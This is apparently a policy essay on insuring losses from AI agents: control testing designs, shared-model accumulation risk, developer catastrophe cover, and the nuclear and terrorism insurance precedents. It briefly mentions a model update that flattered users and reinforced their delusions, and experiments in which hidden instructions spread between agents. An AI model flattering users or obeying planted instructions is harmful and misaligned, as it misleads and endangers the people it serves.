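A control can also block one kind of attack without reducing the total, because attackers adapt. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, once a common way in. At-Bay credits better email filters, but attackers had moved to remote-access systems, which accounted for 87% of its ransomware claims. About a third of all its ransomware claims began with equipment from one manufacturer, SonicWall. Ransomware overall has barely changed since 2021.

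Insurance claims also leave out part of the harm. Pain and Romanosky report that insurers paid close to 70% of the average incident's cost at small and medium-sized firms, but Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. The figures come from different data, and neither includes all the losses of customers and other outsiders.

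### How to test requirements for AI agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare losses at deployers whose insurer, lender or customer required controls with losses at similar deployers that faced no such requirement. The cyber evidence makes it reasonable to expect some benefit from well-chosen controls, but it can't show how large the benefit would be for agents.

Car insurers had an easier job because they had better data. Their research institute rates how well new cars protect people in crashes, and governments count both road deaths and miles driven. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from the late 1990s, and they credit much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. Nobody publishes a comparable rate of mistakes per million tasks for AI agents.

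An insurer could test whether a requirement reduces losses by phasing it in as policies renew. Suppose it covers 4,600 firms whose agents pay invoices. From January, each firm that renews must have its bank enforce a cap on the agent's payments. By the end of June about half the firms will have the cap, and which ones do will depend mostly on the month they first bought a policy. The insurer can compare the losses of firms with and without the cap each month. A wave of fraud in May would hit both groups, so it wouldn't hide the cap's effect, as it might in a comparison of this year with last year.

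Random assignment would be better still, because firms that renew in January may differ from those that renew in July. The insurer could randomly choose half its clients to adopt the cap at their next renewal and let the others wait a year. If 2% of firms without the cap make a claim each year and the cap halves that, the study would need 2,300 firms in each group for about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the cap prevented only a quarter of claims, it would need nearly 11,000 in each group. Few insurers are likely to have that many clients that use AI agents, so several might have to pool their results.

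The study should also count wrong payments in the agents' logs, since there will be far more of those than claims. Both groups would need equally good logs. Otherwise, firms with the new control might look worse because they noticed more mistakes. The insurer, perhaps with brokers' help, would also have to follow firms that left to avoid the requirement, or the remaining clients would look safer than the original group.

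This design would show whether the cap works, but it wouldn't measure moral hazard, because every firm in it has insurance. To measure that, researchers need to compare insured firms with similar uninsured ones. A large customer could unintentionally make this possible by requiring insurance only from suppliers with contracts above $250,000. Suppliers just above and just below that threshold should be similar, unless many keep their contracts small to avoid the rule. If the insured suppliers' agents made fewer costly mistakes, the insurers' requirements would have prevented more of them than moral hazard caused.

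## Will insurers and lenders insist when competition is strong or losses are huge?

An insurer could prove that a control prevents losses and still lose clients to a rival that doesn't require it. Suppose the firm with 4,000 flats would normally pay $42,000 a year to insure its AI agent. One insurer offers the policy for $35,000 if the firm adopts a control that costs $5,000 and cuts expected claims by $9,000. Both sides would gain. But a second insurer, which wants more clients, charges $32,000 and doesn't require the control. The firm saves $8,000 by choosing the second insurer, including the $5,000 it doesn't spend on the control. The second insurer can expect about $38,000 in claims, so it can't offer that price forever, but it may do so for several years.

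### Requirements in a soft market

Insurers call a market soft when competition is strong, and hard when cover is scarce and expensive. Trout expects insurers to do less to prevent losses in a soft market, and to have the money and bargaining power to demand more in a hard one. He cites research on housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in reducing losses.

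Even after eight quarters of falling prices, American cyber insurers still make some demands. Brokers warn that firms without multi-factor authentication may get no quote, and Trout cites the broker Gallagher as saying that some insurers make it a condition of cover.

This is evidence that a requirement can survive competition, but multi-factor authentication is an easy case. Nearly every applicant now reports having it, so an insurer loses little business by refusing the rest. Insurers also began to insist on it when ransomware losses had made cover hard to find elsewhere. Neither condition holds for controls on AI agents. Few firms have had an outsider test their agents, so an insurer that required a test would turn away most of its applicants at a time when rivals are cutting prices.

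### Loans with fewer covenants

Lenders have given up more. A covenant-lite loan doesn't require the borrower to meet a financial ratio every quarter, and usually restricts the borrower only when the borrower does something specific, such as taking on more debt. By the early 2020s about nine in ten outstanding American leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) were covenant-lite, according to PitchBook LCD data. In 2007 the share was less than a quarter. Lenders gave up the quarterly tests because borrowers could get loans without them elsewhere.

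The figure overstates how much control lenders have lost. In *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (2020), Berlin, Nini and Yu found that borrowers with covenant-lite loans almost always had financial covenants in their revolving credit lines. A small group of banks therefore still monitors the borrower. Project finance lenders, such as those for Rio Grande LNG, also still impose many covenants.

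Lenders that give up protections for their own money seem unlikely to insist on protections that mostly benefit outsiders. But a covenant on AI agents might be easier to obtain than a financial one. Borrowers resist financial covenants because a bad quarter can put them in breach and give their lenders power over them. A promise to limit an agent's payments is a small burden, and a competent borrower can always keep it.

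Lenders may also have mixed motives, because many have lent to companies that need AI to spread quickly. A bank that has financed a data centre, for example, gets its money back only if businesses keep buying computing power. Trout and colleagues describe the American economy as increasingly a leveraged bet on AI. They put technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year. By October 2026, Fortune was reporting that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion.

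This probably has little effect on how the bank treats the flats firm, whose agent uses a negligible share of any data centre. It matters more when banks decide together, or through a trade association, whether to make strict controls standard. Even then, data-centre lenders have reasons to be lenient but also a reason to want safer agents, since a disaster that turned the public against AI would hurt them badly. But each bank would bear the cost of its own strictness and share the benefit with every other lender.

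### A thousand policies and one model

Competition may keep insurers from insisting on controls for ordinary losses. They may not cover very large losses at all, because many policyholders could claim at once (accumulation risk).

An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, expects ten claims a year. If the losses are independent, it will have no more than 19 claims in 199 years out of 200, so it can safely sell this cover with $19 million available.

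Now suppose that all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that costs every one of them $1 million. The average loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other year.

The insurer has to keep that $1 billion available, and investors want to be paid for providing it. The table assumes they want 8% a year more than they could earn on safe assets, and it leaves out the insurer's other costs and profit. The middle column assumes that three models, each with its own 1% chance of failing, serve 80% of the clients in equal shares.

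| | Independent losses | Three models serve 80% of clients | One model serves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed to survive 199 years in 200 | $19 million | $270 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per client | $10,700 | $29,300 | $83,000 |

The middle column is closest to today's market, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of deployments. Few clients would pay $83,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also think that clients in the real market would not pay a premium reflecting the worst shared loss.

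The example exaggerates the danger in some ways. A faulty model would rarely cost every client the full amount. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps much less when a model makes worse decisions than when it stops working, because somebody has to notice the problem before switching. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

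The example also leaves out other shared causes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on. A court ruling could make thousands of firms liable for something they all do. Researchers have also shown in experiments that hidden instructions can spread from one agent to another.

### Why insurers cap and exclude shared losses

Cyber insurers have so far coped with events that hit many policyholders at once. Trout puts insured losses at about $3 billion for the NotPetya attack in 2017 and between $400 million and $1.5 billion for the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024. Neither event destabilised the market. But he acknowledges that insurers stayed profitable partly because their policies capped or excluded catastrophic losses. Swiss Re has estimated that more than 90% of the world's cyber losses are uninsured.

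A change in American tax law provides evidence that a shortage of capital limits how much cyber insurance insurers sell. Many insurers pass part of their cyber risk to sister companies abroad, often in Bermuda, and a 2017 reform made this more expensive. *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) compares insurers that relied heavily on this practice with insurers that didn't. The reform lowered the growth of the first group's cyber premiums by an estimated 14% in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 22% in 2020, but had no significant effect on their other insurance. Clients' demand for cyber cover presumably hadn't changed, but affordable capital to support it had become scarcer, and outside investors charge a lot to take on risks they understand poorly.

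For AI agents, insurers mostly use exclusions and low limits, which Trout and colleagues call "blunt (but effective)". In the one-model example, the insurer could cap its total payout for any single model failure at $50 million. It would then need $50 million instead of $1 billion, but each client would recover just $50,000 of its $1 million loss. Leung and colleagues examined 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that publicly offers cover for losses that one model causes across the clients of many insurers.

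Caps and exclusions keep the insurer solvent but weaken it as a regulator. An insurer that doesn't pay when a shared model fails has no financial reason to ask whether the flats firm has a backup, or how quickly its staff would notice that the agent had started making strange decisions. The firm and its customers still have a reason to ask, but each would bear only its own share of a loss that might run to billions.

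### Compulsory insurance for developers

Trout would deal with the largest risks by requiring a few developers of the most advanced models to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy could not exclude biological weapons, the failure of critical infrastructure or system-wide failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive (an insurer owned by the company it covers).

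Nobody sells such a policy today. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If the developers didn't, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly.

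A mutual would solve the competitive problem, because a developer that disliked its demands couldn't leave for a cheaper insurer. It could also borrow its members' engineers, who understand the technology better than any insurer. However, a mutual with five members can't spread risk widely. If one caused a $2 billion loss, the other four might each have to pay about $500 million. All five would also share an interest in rules that let them release models quickly.

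Trout considers two other objections. The first is that insurers might lobby against stronger liability laws, though he cites a study of American reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them. The second is that governments might leave the work to the mutual and never develop their own expertise. Trout takes this worry seriously, but notes that insurers sometimes test a safeguard that legislators later require, as they did with airbags.

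### The nuclear precedent

Much of this is modelled on American nuclear insurance. In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it available by changing both liability and insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the resulting liability as strict, exclusive and limited, meaning that the reactor's operator is liable whether or not it was careless, nobody else is liable, and the amount it owes is capped.

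Insurers pooled their money to provide the first layer of cover, now about $500 million. Reactor owners together pay for the next $13 billion or so, which gives each owner a reason to care about safety at everybody else's reactors. The government is responsible for the third layer.

Inspections of nuclear plants seem to have worked well. The insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers who visit each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium. Their ratings of the plants correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. Owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which members of the industry's mutual must join. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their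 jobs.

But nuclear insurance is a less encouraging example of insurers preventing accidents on their own. Insurers had covered reactors for 22 years when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and the industry founded its institute only after that. A federal regulator was also inspecting plants, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from insurance. Adjusted for inflation, the insurers' pool offers little more cover now than it did in 1957. Even with good data and regular inspections, private insurers have not taken on most of a catastrophic risk.

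*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to the development of advanced AI. CSIS thinks the parallel is limited. The United States has only about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses. The comparison fits AI developers better than it fits the losses, because there are few developers but the losses could occur anywhere.

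Scattered losses also make it hard to decide when a higher layer of cover should start paying. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, provides cover in layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a model update makes the flats agent pay fake plumbers and a bank's agent accept false complaints, the insurers could argue for years over whether that was one incident or two.

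Under exclusive liability, only the developer is liable for a catastrophe, so a deployer that switched off safeguards would have less to fear from victims' claims. The developer would need to require safeguards in its contracts with deployers and recover money from any that broke those terms. It might then become a stricter private regulator than any of the deployers' insurers.

### Government guarantees

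Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. According to Trout, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Many loans required borrowers to be insured, so lenders' conditions helped to halt large construction projects. Insurers did not offer cover in return for better security before they began refusing it.

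Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers have to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its relevant premiums from the previous year, and then 20% of the remaining losses. If an insurer with $500 million in premiums had $1 billion in claims from a large attack, it would pay $280 million and the government $720 million. The Treasury has to recover some or all of its share through a surcharge on commercial policies, depending on the size of the total loss.

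Several proposals would do something similar for AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered guarantee but introduce it in stages.

The main objection to a public guarantee is moral hazard. An insurer that keeps only 20% of a loss above its deductible has less reason to pay for inspections that might prevent it. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme purely a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made firms less careful. The surcharge doesn't fix this, because careful and careless policyholders both pay it. Moral hazard could be worse with AI, since a developer has far more control over its model than a building owner has over terrorist attacks.

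*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters that no private insurer could cover, and charge each developer a fee based on how dangerous experts judge its work to be. The experts would include the developers themselves, and their estimates would be scored by a method designed to reward honest answers. These fees would preserve some incentive to be careful. But there would be almost no actual disasters to check the estimates against, and developers would save a lot of money if the estimates were low.

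Trout and colleagues think a better answer is that the government already provides a free guarantee, because it would probably step in after a disaster anyway. By promising the money in advance, it can demand safeguards and fees in return. The government has made a modest profit from the nuclear scheme.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, would start by copying a cheaper part of the terrorism programme. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and nearly all the relevant insurers have to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. A similar exercise for AI would show insurers how many of their clients depend on the same model, without committing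 the government to cover anyone's losses. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters may be much harder to describe in advance.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise money from investors. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), investors put money into a fund and receive high yearly payments from a developer. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. A developer with better safety ratings would pay less. (Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he could benefit from such a market.)

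Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and estimate that investors would want 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but that is still far less than the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually coincide with stock market crashes. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe probably would. Bonds covering AI catastrophes would also need a clear rule for when to pay, and Leung and colleagues think the lack of one explains why nobody has issued any. Downtime, for example, would be a poor trigger, because a model might be offline for two days and cause few insured losses, or stay online and cause billions.

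### What would reach an ordinary deployer

Most of these remedies are aimed at developers or insurers, so they would affect the flats firm only indirectly.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What changes for the flats firm |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory catastrophe cover | Developers of the most advanced models | Perhaps a safer model and stricter terms of use |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers | Perhaps a safer model |
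| Federal reinsurance | Government and insurers | Its insurer might cover failures of a shared model |
| Yearly disaster scenarios | Government and insurers | Its insurer might ask which model it uses |
| Compulsory cover for certain uses of AI | Deployers | It has to buy insurance if its use is on the list |
| A mutual for one industry | Deployers in that industry | It can join and help set the rules |
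| A second model provider | The deployer | It can switch if its usual model fails |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain applications, which could include some agents. Trout argues that under broad requirements, insurers would compete on price and exclude the worst risks. That is a fair concern about catastrophes, but many deployers can't pay for even a $10 million loss. A requirement limited to agents that move money or handle sensitive records would at least make someone with enough assets responsible for a loss that size. The law would have to forbid the most important exclusions, or firms would buy the cheapest policy that satisfied it.

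Leung and colleagues consider mutual insurers plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Property management might be one, since property managers' AI agents read similar emails and pay similar contractors. A mutual could require every member to keep a backup model ready and test it on old repair requests. The mutual would still need outside reinsurance if most members used the same main model.

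Simple controls can also make a shared failure smaller. Suppose each of the 1,000 clients has its bank limit its agent's payments to $20,000 a day. If a faulty update made every agent pay fraudulent invoices for two days before anyone noticed, the clients would lose a total of at most $40 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer could cover that without a mutual or a government guarantee. But the limit wouldn't protect against leaked bank details, and the insurer would still have to require it when its rivals didn't.
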